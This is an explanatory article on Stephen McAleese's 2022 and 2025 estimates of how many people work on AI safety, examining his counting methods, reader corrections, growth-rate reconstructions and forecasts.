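# Stephen McAleese's estimates of the number of AI safety researchers

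## The 2022 count of 400 researchers and how it was made

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, has published two estimates of the number of AI safety researchers, the people who work on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. His first estimate, published in September 2022, was about 400 people, and his second, published in September 2025, was about 1,100.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives a count of about 300 technical researchers and about 100 non-technical ones. McAleese posted it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. Commenters began sending corrections within hours, and he revised the tables over the next few days, so the figures that people now cite are partly based on their comments.

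### Why count, and whom

McAleese made the count to judge how neglected AI safety is, meaning how few people or resources it has. He starts from the premise that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. If this is read literally as an inverse proportion, a newcomer to a field of 300 adds a third of what the same person would add to a field of 100, so a headcount that is off by a factor of three puts the estimated value of joining off by the same factor.

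People were already giving career advice on this basis. Three months earlier tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, had argued that with only 100 to 200 people doing such research full time, a large share of effective altruists at the start of their careers should try it for a few months. (tlevin withdrew the advice in May 2023. The headcount was not the reason: governance work had come to look more tractable, and alignment research less so.)

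McAleese treats AI safety and AI alignment as the same thing, which he defines as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This work tends to concern AI's long-term effects, so it excludes the safety of self-driving cars and most research on bias. He uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including research scientists, engineers and analysts. He counts researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one. Technical research means machine-learning or conceptual work that bears directly on safety. Non-technical research means governance, policy and "meta-level" work, such as his own post.

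### The estimates that came before

The earlier headcounts that McAleese collected range from about 50 to about 300, partly because some cover only technical researchers and others cover everyone in the field. For technical research alone, he cites a Vox article that gives about 50 people in 2020, a presentation that gives fewer than 100 in 2021, and two forum posts from 2022, one that gives about 150 and another by tlevin. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had estimated on Twitter that there were about ten groups of about ten researchers each, or 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. For everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI, technical or not, the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives about 300, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. A higher figure, of a different kind, is that 450 of about 2,000 "highly engaged"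 effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021.

Most of these numbers had little evidence behind them. Todd later said his Twitter figure was off the top of his head and a year out of date. tlevin had combined two older guesses, a survey answer that included governance staff, and the number of facilitators on a training course, most of whom did not work in the field. The 80,000 Hours figure was better supported. Its estimator went through AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field, and judged what proportion of each organization's listed employees worked directly on existential risk. According to the footnote in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, this involved a lot of subjective judgement, and the total would be too low if AI Watch lacked data on some organizations and too high if it listed people twice or had kept people who had left. The first concern was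 justified, as a commenter who checked the database in late 2022 could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI in it.

Well-informed people disagreed widely in the comments under tlevin's post. Gavin called 100 to 200 a serious undercount. His list from two years earlier came to 300, including strategy and policy people, and he guessed 350 full-time equivalents for 2022. tlevin replied that the list had 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose website showed nine research staff, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, whose entire staff was 24. Gavin explained that he had counted CHAI's PhD students. On 1 July 2022, McAleese commented that 100 to 200 sounded right to him as an order of magnitude. The final version of his own list of technical researchers totaled 277.

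### The organizational estimate

McAleese calls his method an organizational estimate. He listed the organizations that work on AI safety, estimated how many people at each did so full time, added an entry for people outside all of them, and summed the estimates. He most trusted web pages on which an organization lists its researchers, followed by asking people who worked there, then a set of scripts that collected publications and posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee figures. With the scripts, he counted how many different people had written posts on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical writing on alignment), DeepMind papers with a safety tag, and OpenAI papers, which he had sorted himself into safety and other work.

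The scripts find everyone named on a safety paper, including co-authors who may have spent only a tenth of a year on it. Staff pages share this weakness to a lesser degree. Converting authors to FTEs requires a guess, and the estimates for the big companies depend heavily on it.

Each row of the table has a point estimate, lower and upper bounds meant to contain the true number with 95% probability, and a grade of low, medium or high for how much information McAleese had and how confident he was. Thomas and Eli (2022) provide a useful check on the technical rows. They spent about 75 hours surveying the field that same year for *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which gives a rough size for each group. The table below compares their figures with a selection of his.

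| Technical group | McAleese's estimate | His bounds | His confidence | Thomas and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other (independents, students, trainees) | 80 | 15–150 | Medium | no single figure |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 | Medium | about 20 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium | 20–25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low | about 35 technical staff |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High | 12–15 |
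| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 | High | 11 |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | High | about 20 |
| Ought | not listed | – | – | 10 employees |
| All 22 technical rows | 277 | 99–558 | Medium | – |

McAleese's estimates agree well with Thomas and Eli's for most groups. Using their numbers for the named groups, and adding Ought, would raise his total by about 50, to about 327. This is probably too high, since not all of Anthropic's technical staff were working on safety. The comparison does count against McAleese's confidence grades, because he graded his confidence in the Conjecture estimate as high, but that estimate is half the size of theirs.

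The non-technical table has 13 rows and no comparable check. Its largest entries, at 10 people each, are the Washington think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, DeepMind, and another "Other" row. The rows sum to 86, with bounds of 41 and 203. Together the two tables give 363 people, with bounds of 140 and 761. McAleese rounded the technical count from 277 to 300, the non-technical count from 86 to 100, and the total from 363 to 400. He considered the technical figure more accurate because technical research is more clearly defined and he had spent more time on it. He also noted that he had probably missed some organizations, so the true figures could be higher. In his conclusion, he wrote that, to be conservative, the right order of magnitude was around 100.

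The "Other" row is the most worrying. It supplies 80 of the 277, more than DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research combined. It is a hand-made list of people on the Alignment Forum who did not work at any of the other organizations. Some were independent researchers, some were in training programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine, and some were master's or PhD students studying AI safety. A forum post is weak evidence of a full-time job, and in the curve that McAleese fitted to six months of the forum's output, about 80 authors had posted once, 16 twice and six three times. McAleese seems to concede that many of those authors might not belong in an FTE count, since the lower bound for this row is only 15.

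### How wide the interval should be

The ranges for the totals come from adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, which does not give a 95% interval for the sum. The technical total would be as low as 99 only if all 22 rows were at the bottom of their ranges, and as high as 558 only if they were all at the top. If the errors in the rows are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

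The usual way to allow for this is to take the distance from each point estimate to its bound, square the distances, add them, and take the square root. Doing this arithmetic on the published technical table gives

$$277-\sqrt{5416}\approx 203 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 277+\sqrt{9485}\approx 374,$$

or roughly 200 to 375, well under half the width of the published range. The same sum for the non-technical table gives about 70 to 128. It also shows where the remaining doubt sits. The "Other" row alone contributes 4,225 of the 5,416 on the low side and 4,900 of the 9,485 on the high side, so better staff lists for MIRI or Redwood Research would hardly narrow the result, while a better idea of what the independents and students were doing would narrow it a great deal.

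The errors in these estimates are probably not independent, though, because one person made them all with one idea of what counts as safety work. A mistake in that idea would push many rows the same way. A reader who doesn't count doctoral students in alignment groups as full-time researchers, for example, would have to lower the figures for CHAI, the academic labs of Sam Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, and a good part of "Other". A year after the post, one reader doubted that OpenAI had even ten people working fully on long-term risks, since most of its safety effort seemed to go to nearer problems. Anyone who excluded work on nearer problems would have to lower the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic too. Shared errors like these are a good reason to keep a range closer to the published one. The narrower range is right only for a reader who accepts McAleese's definitions and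 doubts only his counts.

### What the readers changed

The dispute over the CHAI row was about who counts as an AI safety researcher. The first version of the table listed 30 people there, but one reader could find only about six who did recognizable alignment research. McAleese went back to the centre's website and found 40 names, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He counted students and interns as researchers but doubted that all of them were full time, so he settled on 25. MIRI's site showed one leader and nine research staff, so he cut his estimate there from 15 to 10.

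Thomas Kwa, another commenter, found a clearer mistake, which was that the first version counted some people twice. It had a row for Alignment Forum authors, but many of them worked at organizations that had their own rows, such as Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI. Kwa estimated that four or five of the year's top authors were counted twice. McAleese then looked up each author from about the previous six months individually, and on 2 October he replaced his rows for independent and other researchers with the single row of 80.

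The non-technical table changed most. A commenter called Mauricio argued that its first total, 93, should be about 55. He said that the Berkeley and Stanford existential risk initiatives (BERI and SERI) had no full-time non-technical researchers, though the table listed 15. He also said that Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, had about three full-time equivalents, not the ten listed, and that CSET did not focus on AI safety and should count for only a few people. McAleese at first replied that Mauricio's estimate seemed more accurate than his own. He removed BERI and SERI, cut Epoch from 10 to 4, and lowered the counts for three other institutes after a second round of objections. He also moved GoodAI, a company listed with ten people, to the technical table.

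McAleese lowered the total from 93 to 86, not to Mauricio's 55. He kept CSET at ten because it had a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 researchers around them, and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. Mauricio replied that a reliable source had told him the number focused on safety was well under ten. McAleese also added eight people at Rethink Priorities and five at Open Philanthropy, both of which Mauricio had included in his 55, and doubled his counts for OpenAI and DeepMind from five to ten each. He added ten "Other" researchers after finding about eight people on Google Scholar with an "AI governance" label who were not at any listed organization, though Mauricio thought four was more accurate. In all, the corrections removed 40 people from the table and added 33.

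Most of the remaining gap comes from CSET, the two companies and "Other", and the rows for the companies and "Other" are graded low confidence. A policy specialist commenting under tlevin's post that summer had guessed that only about 25 people did good applied AI policy work, and said he would be highly sceptical of any list with more than 75. His category was narrower than McAleese's because it left out strategy research, but his guess is another reason to treat the round figure of 100 as somewhat high.

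McAleese's technical total matched Todd's latest estimate, which Todd gave in October as 300 researchers and considered more likely too high than too low. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the 80,000 Hours estimate for the whole field to 400. McAleese made his last additions in February 2023, two small academic groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon with five people in total. He never applied the corrections to the separate table behind his growth curve, which still has CHAI at 30 and MIRI at 15.

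## The 2025 count of 1,100 and whom it misses

McAleese published his second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), on 27 September 2025. He estimated about 600 technical FTEs and about 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Readers on the two forums again sent corrections. Some also objected that the method leaves out people who work on AI safety but don't belong to an AI safety organization.

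### How McAleese made the new list

McAleese found organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. He recorded each organization's founding date, closing date (if it had closed), type of work and number of FTEs.

The post doesn't explain where the FTE figures came from. When readers asked, McAleese replied that he had looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn data, research output and the people associated with that output. The final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information". A researcher at CHAI asked whether Gemini had supplied any of the staff numbers. McAleese said he had used it only to find organizations, and had then visited their websites himself to make the estimates.

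Team pages are a good source for counting a small group that does only safety research, but a poor one for a large company or university centre, because an outsider can't see how the staff divide their time. For Google DeepMind, McAleese used its safety research agenda and output, and tried to count only the teams that work on safety or interpretability full time.

### The results

McAleese's technical total is 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations. The table below shows his eight largest entries of each kind.

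| Technical organization | FTEs | Non-technical organization | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 40 |
| METR | 31 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | CSET | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
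| MATS | 20 | Pause AI | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | The Future Society | 18 |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit, both test advanced models. Goodfire is a company that researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The European AI Office helps enforce the European Union's AI Act, and Pause AI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems.

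The five largest technical entries account for 181 of the 604 FTEs, while the 38 organizations with five FTEs or fewer account for only 128 in total. Misjudging the size of one large company can therefore throw the total off as much as missing ten small groups.

The active technical organizations McAleese lists have 190 FTEs in miscellaneous work, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evals (tests of what models can do and how they behave) and 82 in the safety of large language models. McAleese names miscellaneous work, language-model safety and interpretability as the top three by both organizations and FTEs. This ranking is correct by number of organizations, but evals has more FTEs than language-model safety, all of them at just three organizations. The figures for each type are rough because every organization has only one label. McAleese puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability,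 although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety-related teams there, including separate ones for control, alignment evaluations and stress-testing. On the non-technical side, governance has 223 FTEs, research 161 and advocacy 79.

The tables and the text of the post don't quite agree. The technical table has 69 rows that add up to 629 FTEs, but the totals beneath it are 70 and 645. Those totals are left over from the first version, in which Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. A reader noticed, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. Three of the 69 organizations have closed: MIRI's technical research, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Without their 25 FTEs the total is 604, as in the text, though at 66 organizations and not 67. (MIRI reappears in the non-technical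 table as an advocacy group of five.)

The non-technical table lists 45 organizations and 489 FTEs, but the text gives 49 and 500. The first version had the lower figures in both places, so McAleese probably added four small organizations to his spreadsheet and forgot to copy them into the post. The total rounds to 1,100 either way, since it is 1,093 with the table's figure and 1,104 with the text's.

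### What changed since 2022

The 2025 tables have no lower and upper bounds and no confidence grades. The bounds in the 2022 tables were wide, but they showed which rows McAleese trusted least. Without them, 50 people at a government institute and one person at a tiny nonprofit look equally certain, and readers can't work out a range for the total.

McAleese also dropped the "Other" rows, which in 2022 had held 80 technical and 10 non-technical people outside the listed organizations. Some of those people are now covered by other rows: MATS has 20 FTEs, and two individual researchers, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have one each. Most independent researchers no longer appear in the count. The omission makes the technical field's growth look slower than it was, at least by McAleese's own estimates. Without "Other" in either count, the technical total tripled, from 197 to 604, whereas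 the published totals only slightly more than doubled.

The range of work is wider too. The technical table now includes five AI security organizations, with 21 FTEs, and the non-technical table includes campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. Government offices make up a good part of the increase. The British institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed when McAleese made his first count, have a total of 135 FTEs, about an eighth of the field.

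In 2022, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk. The 2025 post does not define the term, and the CHAI researcher asked him to add a definition. Another reader asked whether the count covered only misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. McAleese answered that the technical organizations worked on various risks, including misuse.

Some of the apparent growth in non-technical work comes from this broader list. The 12 organizations in both non-technical tables grew from 76 FTEs to 166, and organizations founded in 2022 or later account for another 216. The remaining 107 FTEs, more than a fifth of the 2025 non-technical total, are at ten organizations that existed by 2021 but were missing from the 2022 table, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. Including them gives little evidence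 of whether the field has grown.

### People missing from the technical count

The most important objection came from the CHAI researcher, in a comment on the EA Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He argued that McAleese had estimated the number of people working at AI safety organizations, which was well below the number working on AI safety. He said much of the work happens at places that don't call themselves safety organizations, and he could confirm this for academia, his own area. He accepted that the estimate also included people at safety organizations who don't work on safety, but he expected that error to be smaller.

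McAleese agreed and said he was using the staff of these organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said his count would leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. Under his own unit, though, someone who spends half their time on safety should count as half an FTE. The CHAI researcher replied that the count also misses people who work on safety more or less full time but don't use the label. McAleese said he might add an "other" category.

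The same commenter estimated that CHAI itself had 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese did not respond to this point, and the row still lists 10. His 2022 figure for CHAI was 25. CHAI is unlikely to have shrunk by more than half, and a change in whom McAleese counted is a likelier explanation for the drop.

Chinese groups are also underrepresented. The technical table lists only one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The CHAI researcher said many more were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and suggested that McAleese look through Chinese research institutes. He also mentioned American "Responsible AI" initiatives, which might belong depending on the definition. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organizations as possible and asked for the names of any he had missed. Arb Research found that academic safety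 research in China was growing, so this gap will probably widen if the list isn't updated.

Another reader thought dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing from the table. McAleese said he had never come across the ones this reader listed and would work on including them. If the missing organizations are about the size of the small groups already in the table, which average between three and four FTEs, 30 of them would add about 100 people.

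Readers were also surprised by how few people McAleese had found at the big AI companies. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, but the table listed 30. McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating both DeepMind and Anthropic, which had grown quickly, and that many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

The *Shallow review*, which McAleese co-wrote less than three months after his count, suggests that he was right to worry. It names 29 people under DeepMind and 17 under OpenAI, only as examples, and not all of them work on safety full time. His table has 30 for DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, which is lower than the 20 he gave OpenAI in 2022. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) gives a much higher figure of about 200 people at OpenAI alone in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

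How much to raise the companies' figures depends on what counts as safety work. Arb Research put the people doing "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves as its developers want, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Most of them are on the teams that prepare models for release. Including them could nearly double McAleese's technical total, but someone who sees their work as ordinary product development rather than a way to reduce existential risk would add very few of them.

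The technical table also overcounts some people. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, with 48 FTEs between them, train or host researchers, some of whom may also appear in other rows. But the undercounts look larger. Correcting only CHAI and DeepMind would add 18 FTEs, and restoring the 2022 figure for "Other", less the 20 FTEs now listed under MATS, would add 60 more. That gives about 680 without counting the missing Chinese groups, the academics without the label or the rest of the companies' staff, so the technical figure of 600 is probably too low.

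### Organizations that do more than AI safety

The non-technical total, by contrast, is probably too high, at least under the 2022 definition. McAleese had listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a member of the centre said its work ranges very widely across AI governance, ethics and the humanities. He guessed that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. He expected the same problem with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

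McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff focused on AI safety, that some guesses might be too high, and that he could lower the figure for the Leverhulme Centre. A quarter of 25 is about six, close to his 2022 estimate for the centre, which he cut from 10 to 4 after readers objected. The published 2025 table still lists 25.

CSET is a similar case, with 20 FTEs in the new table although one commenter called 10 too high in 2022. Counting only a quarter of the staff listed for the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and CSET would remove about 56 FTEs and leave roughly 430. The European AI Office could change the total nearly as much, because McAleese doesn't explain his count of 50 and many of the rules the office handles have little to do with existential risk.

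The Leverhulme member also couldn't see why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not the other leading companies. This was only partly correct, since OpenAI is in both tables and Anthropic is in the technical one, though xAI is in neither. But it is odd that McAleese lists 10 non-technical FTEs each for DeepMind and OpenAI and none for Anthropic. He promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. Adding a few governance teams would offset some of the overcounting, though probably not all of it.

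But the estimate of 500 is too low if non-technical safety means AI governance in general. One commenter described a "gigantic literature" in the social sciences on AI governance and on policies to prevent existential risks, and McAleese's list of organizations covers little of it.

### Google Scholar profiles

McAleese offers one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on his list. In 2022 he found about 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles. By 2025 there were over 300.

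Researchers choose these tags themselves, and nobody checks them. Both a lawyer who studies corporate compliance and someone who studies the control of superintelligent systems can use the tag, and neither has to work on the subject full time. Some of the increase may also come from people who were already doing this kind of work and started calling it AI governance when the term became fashionable. The rise is good evidence that more academics want colleagues to associate them with the subject, but weak evidence about how many FTEs are working to reduce existential risk. The number of profiles rose almost sevenfold, which roughly matches the almost sixfold rise in McAleese's non-technical total, but a broader meaning of "AI governance" could have raised both.

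In 2022, McAleese used the profiles to find the eight or so people outside his listed organizations. He reports no such check for 2025. If the proportion were the same as in 2022, more than 50 of the 300 would be missing from his tables.

### Revisions since September 2025

McAleese has corrected the duplicate row for Apart Research and raised the non-technical total in the text from 489 to 500. The published tables still have no "other" category and no non-technical row for Anthropic or xAI, and he has not reduced the count for the Leverhulme Centre. As of mid-2026, 1,100 was still his latest estimate. The *Shallow review* gives no total for the field.

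## The growth rates and the forecast of 1,000 researchers

McAleese has counted the field only twice, so he has no headcounts for the years before 2022 or for 2023 and 2024. To estimate growth, he worked out each organization's past size from its founding date and current size, added up the organizations for each year, and fitted a curve to the totals. His two posts make different assumptions about how organizations grow, which affects the estimated growth rate more than the change in the data does.

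### How McAleese filled in the missing years

In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organization had grown linearly from zero people at its founding to its current size (the linear-growth rule). In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he assumed that each had been its current size since its founding (the constant-size rule). For example, if an organization founded in 2015 has 10 people in 2025, the linear-growth rule gives it 5 people in 2020 and the constant-size rule gives it 10.

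If organization $i$ was founded in year $F_i$ and has $S_i$ people in the year of the count, $T$, the totals for an earlier year $t$ are

$$N_{\text{linear}}(t)=\sum_{F_i\le t} S_i\,\frac{t-F_i}{T-F_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{constant}}(t)=\sum_{F_i\le t} S_i,$$

leaving out organizations that have closed.

Under the linear-growth rule, McAleese found that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. The number of organizations had grown by 14% a year. Some of the founding dates for academic groups were rough guesses, though he said the model was fairly robust to them. He fitted the curves to his older table, which has 18 rows and 237 people, so he describes the curve as starting from about 200 researchers in 2022, although his final count was 277. Fifty of the 237 are in a row for the Alignment Forum, which he treated as an organization founded in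 2018.

Under the constant-size rule, his 2025 figures are 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for technical organizations, starting from 2010.

The drop from 28% to 21% looks like a slowdown, but it comes from the change of rule. An exponential curve fitted to the 2025 technical table gives 21% under the constant-size rule, as McAleese reported, and about 31% under the linear-growth rule. The constant-size rule makes the early years larger, so the field has less growing left to do. (One reader contrasted the 21% with growth of 30–40% a year among researchers who make AI more capable. Most of that difference disappears under the linear-growth rule.)

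### Comparing the rules with older estimates

McAleese published graphs of his reconstruction but no yearly figures. The table below shows the results of applying both rules to his 2025 technical table, alongside estimates from other sources.

| Year | Constant-size rule | Linear-growth rule | Other estimates of technical researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 22 | at most 30 (a reader's recollection) |
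| 2016 | 108 | 25 | – |
| 2017 | 110 | 34 | about 30 (Todd) |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | about 50 (Vox) |
| 2021 | 264 | 86 | fewer than 100 (a presentation) |
| 2022 | 386 | 131 | 277 (McAleese's count) |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | – |

A LessWrong commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought McAleese's number for that year was too high. He would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and blamed the constant-size rule. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in his table, so the rule gives it 30 safety researchers in every year since then, which is more than half of the total for 2015. McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organization with one FTE and have it grow linearly, although this would be wrong for organizations that grow quickly and then stop.

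The jump from 56 to 108 in 2016 is also artificial. McAleese dates five groups to that year, including OpenAI and CHAI, and the rule adds all 52 of their current FTEs at once.

Up to 2021, the linear-growth rule fits the older estimates much better than the constant-size rule. Those estimates were mostly rough guesses, but the constant-size figures are two or three times as high, which is a large error even allowing for that.

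Both rules give poor estimates for 2022. The linear-growth rule gives zero people to the 14 organizations that the 2025 table dates to that year, although McAleese had counted ten each at Conjecture and the Fund for Alignment Research at the time. Starting every organization with one person raises the total only to about 157. The constant-size rule's estimates are too high for Anthropic (40 people) and Apart Research (30), where McAleese had counted 15 and 4.

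### Growth in technical research since 2022

The annual growth rate over the three years from 2022 depends heavily on the starting point. Growth to 604 FTEs is about 16% a year from the constant-size figure of 386, 66% from the linear-growth figure of 131, and 30% from the snapshot count of 277. The snapshot is the best starting point because McAleese based it on the organizations as they were in 2022. But it includes 80 people in the "Other" row, which he dropped in 2025. Without them, the starting point is 197 and the growth rate is 45%.

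That rate is too high, because the 2025 list includes organizations that McAleese had missed the first time. The 604 FTEs fall into these groups:

| Organizations in the 2025 technical table | FTEs in 2022 count | FTEs in 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the 2022 table | 197 | 223 |
| Founded by 2022 but missing from the 2022 table | not counted | 143 |
| Founded since, and not in the 2022 table | – | 238 |

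The fairest comparison either excludes the 143 FTEs at the missing organizations from both years or includes them in both. Excluding them gives growth from 197 to 461, or about 33% a year. Including them gives growth from 340 to 604, or about 21% a year, which is probably too low because it assumes that these organizations hired nobody in three years. A reasonable estimate from the two counts is therefore growth of 20% to 35% a year.

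Almost all of this growth came from new organizations. The ones McAleese named in 2022 grew by 26 FTEs in total. Anthropic and Apart Research added 51, so the rest shrank by 25 overall. Three of those had closed, and McAleese probably counted some of the others more strictly than before, as with CHAI.

### Growth in non-technical work

The problem is worse for non-technical work. McAleese counted 86 non-technical people in 2022, but the 2025 table implies 294 for that year under the constant-size rule. The annual growth rate to the table's 489 FTEs is 78% starting from 86, but only 18% starting from 294.

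The difference between 86 and 294 has two main causes. The wider 2025 list adds 128 FTEs at organizations that existed by 2022, and the constant-size rule adds another 90 by using 2025 sizes in 2022 for the 12 organizations in both tables. Dropping the ten "Other" people reduces the difference slightly. The published totals of 100 and 500 are therefore a poor basis for a growth rate.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical organizations and FTEs, and attributes it to linear models. But a linear model adds the same number every year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total grows. A straight line fitted to the reconstructed figures adds about 33 FTEs a year, which is growth of 35% in 2016 and only 8% in 2025.

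The 30% may be the compound annual growth rate from the first year to the last. The reconstruction has 10 non-technical FTEs in 2010 and 489 in 2025, which is growth of 30% a year. But all ten in 2010 are DeepMind's governance staff, whom the constant-size rule places at the company from its founding year. If DeepMind had two such people in 2010, the rate would be 44%, and if it had none, the rate would be undefined.

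### How the forecasts have done

McAleese forecast 1,000 technical AI safety researchers by the end of the 2020s, but his post gives two versions of the forecast. In the passage on the growth curve, the number rises from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. In the conclusion, it rises from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which implies growth of 16% a year, well below the 28% he had just estimated.

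When he returned to the forecast in 2025, he found that the old curve gave 484 technical FTEs for that year, about 20% below the 604 he had counted. Much of the error came from the older table. Growth of 28% a year from the final count of 277 would have given 581, very close to 604. The match is partly luck, because the 277 includes the "Other" row and the 604 doesn't. Starting from the 197 people at named organizations, the same rate gives 413, about a third too low, mostly because organizations were missing from the first list.

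The forecast of 1,000 researchers by 2028 still looks reasonable. Starting from 604 in September 2025, the field would reach 1,000 in the second half of 2027 at 30% annual growth, in the first half of 2028 at 21%, and in early 2029 at 16%. If 604 is an undercount, the field would reach 1,000 sooner.

His forecast for organizations was much less accurate. He expected the number of technical organizations to grow from about 20 to 40, by 2029 in one passage and by 2030 in another. The 2025 table lists 39 founded by the end of 2022, the year he made the forecast, and 49 founded by the end of 2023. Two of the 39 are individual researchers. The forecast was too low mainly because he knew of only about half of the organizations that already existed.

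In March 2024, Vaipan asked on the EA Forum whether anyone had updated the figure of 400. McAleese suggested extending it at the 28% rate, which he hadn't applied to the whole field in the original post. Eighteen months of growth at that rate gives about 580 people. He added that the true number could be much higher, because he suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organizations linked to effective altruism. The same calculation gives about 840 for September 2025, compared with the 1,100 he later counted.

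### Do the revisions imply an undercount?

Another LessWrong commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between his two posts. The 2022 post implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 post implied more than 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years. The commenter argued that if McAleese is still missing people at the same rate, the current count is too low by 50–100%, which would put the technical total between about 900 and 1,200.

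McAleese attributed the change to including more organizations and switching to a simpler rule that gives higher figures for earlier years. For 2016, the change comes entirely from the new rule, so it is not evidence that he had overlooked anyone. The older table and the 2025 table both give about 25 people for that year under the linear-growth rule, and they give 110 and 108 under the constant-size rule.

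The commenter has a better case for 2022. Adding the 143 FTEs at organizations missing from the first list would raise the 2022 count from 277 to 420, or by about 52%. This is an upper limit, since some of those organizations have grown since then and some of their people, such as the trainees at MATS, were probably already counted under "Other". A gap of 50% in the 2025 count is possible, particularly given the missing academics and company staff, but past omissions don't support a gap of 100%.

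### Did growth level off in 2025?

A reader of the EA Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doubted that an exponential was the right curve. With the 2025 data point included, the graphs of technical organizations and FTEs looked to him more like S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include every organization that would be founded in 2025.

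The table shows the flattening. Organizations founded in 2021, 2022 and 2023 account for 110, 122 and 136 FTEs respectively, those founded in 2024 for 83, and those founded in 2025 for only 24. The three organizations that closed in 2024 had 25 FTEs, so if they drop out of the total in 2025, the field shrinks by one FTE that year. The three months missing from the 2025 data can't explain much of this, since a full year at the same pace would add only about 32 FTEs.

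But new organizations are small, and it takes time for outsiders to hear of them. McAleese's 2022 table listed six organizations founded that year, with 40 people in total. His 2025 table lists 14 organizations founded in 2022, with 122 people. The figures for organizations founded in 2025 will probably rise in a later count too.

The constant-size rule also hides hiring at existing organizations. If Goodfire, founded in 2024, doubled its staff in 2025, the rule would count the new people from 2024. The curve can rise only when someone founds an organization, so a flat year is weak evidence that hiring has slowed.

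### Does output grow with the number of researchers?

McAleese first used Price's law to estimate how much more research a larger field would produce. The law is a conjecture that half of the work in a field comes from the square root of the number of contributors, so in a field of 400 people, 20 would do half the work. He concluded that if the number of researchers grew exponentially, their total output would grow only linearly.

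A reader pointed out that this is wrong, because the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. If the number of researchers grows by 28% a year, its square root grows by 13% a year. Price's law describes how work is divided among researchers, so it also can't predict total work without an assumption about how much the top researchers produce. The law has little evidence behind it, too. *Price distribution* (Glänzel and Schubert, 1985) derives a probability distribution that satisfies the law exactly, but finds no empirical support for using that distribution to model how much researchers publish.

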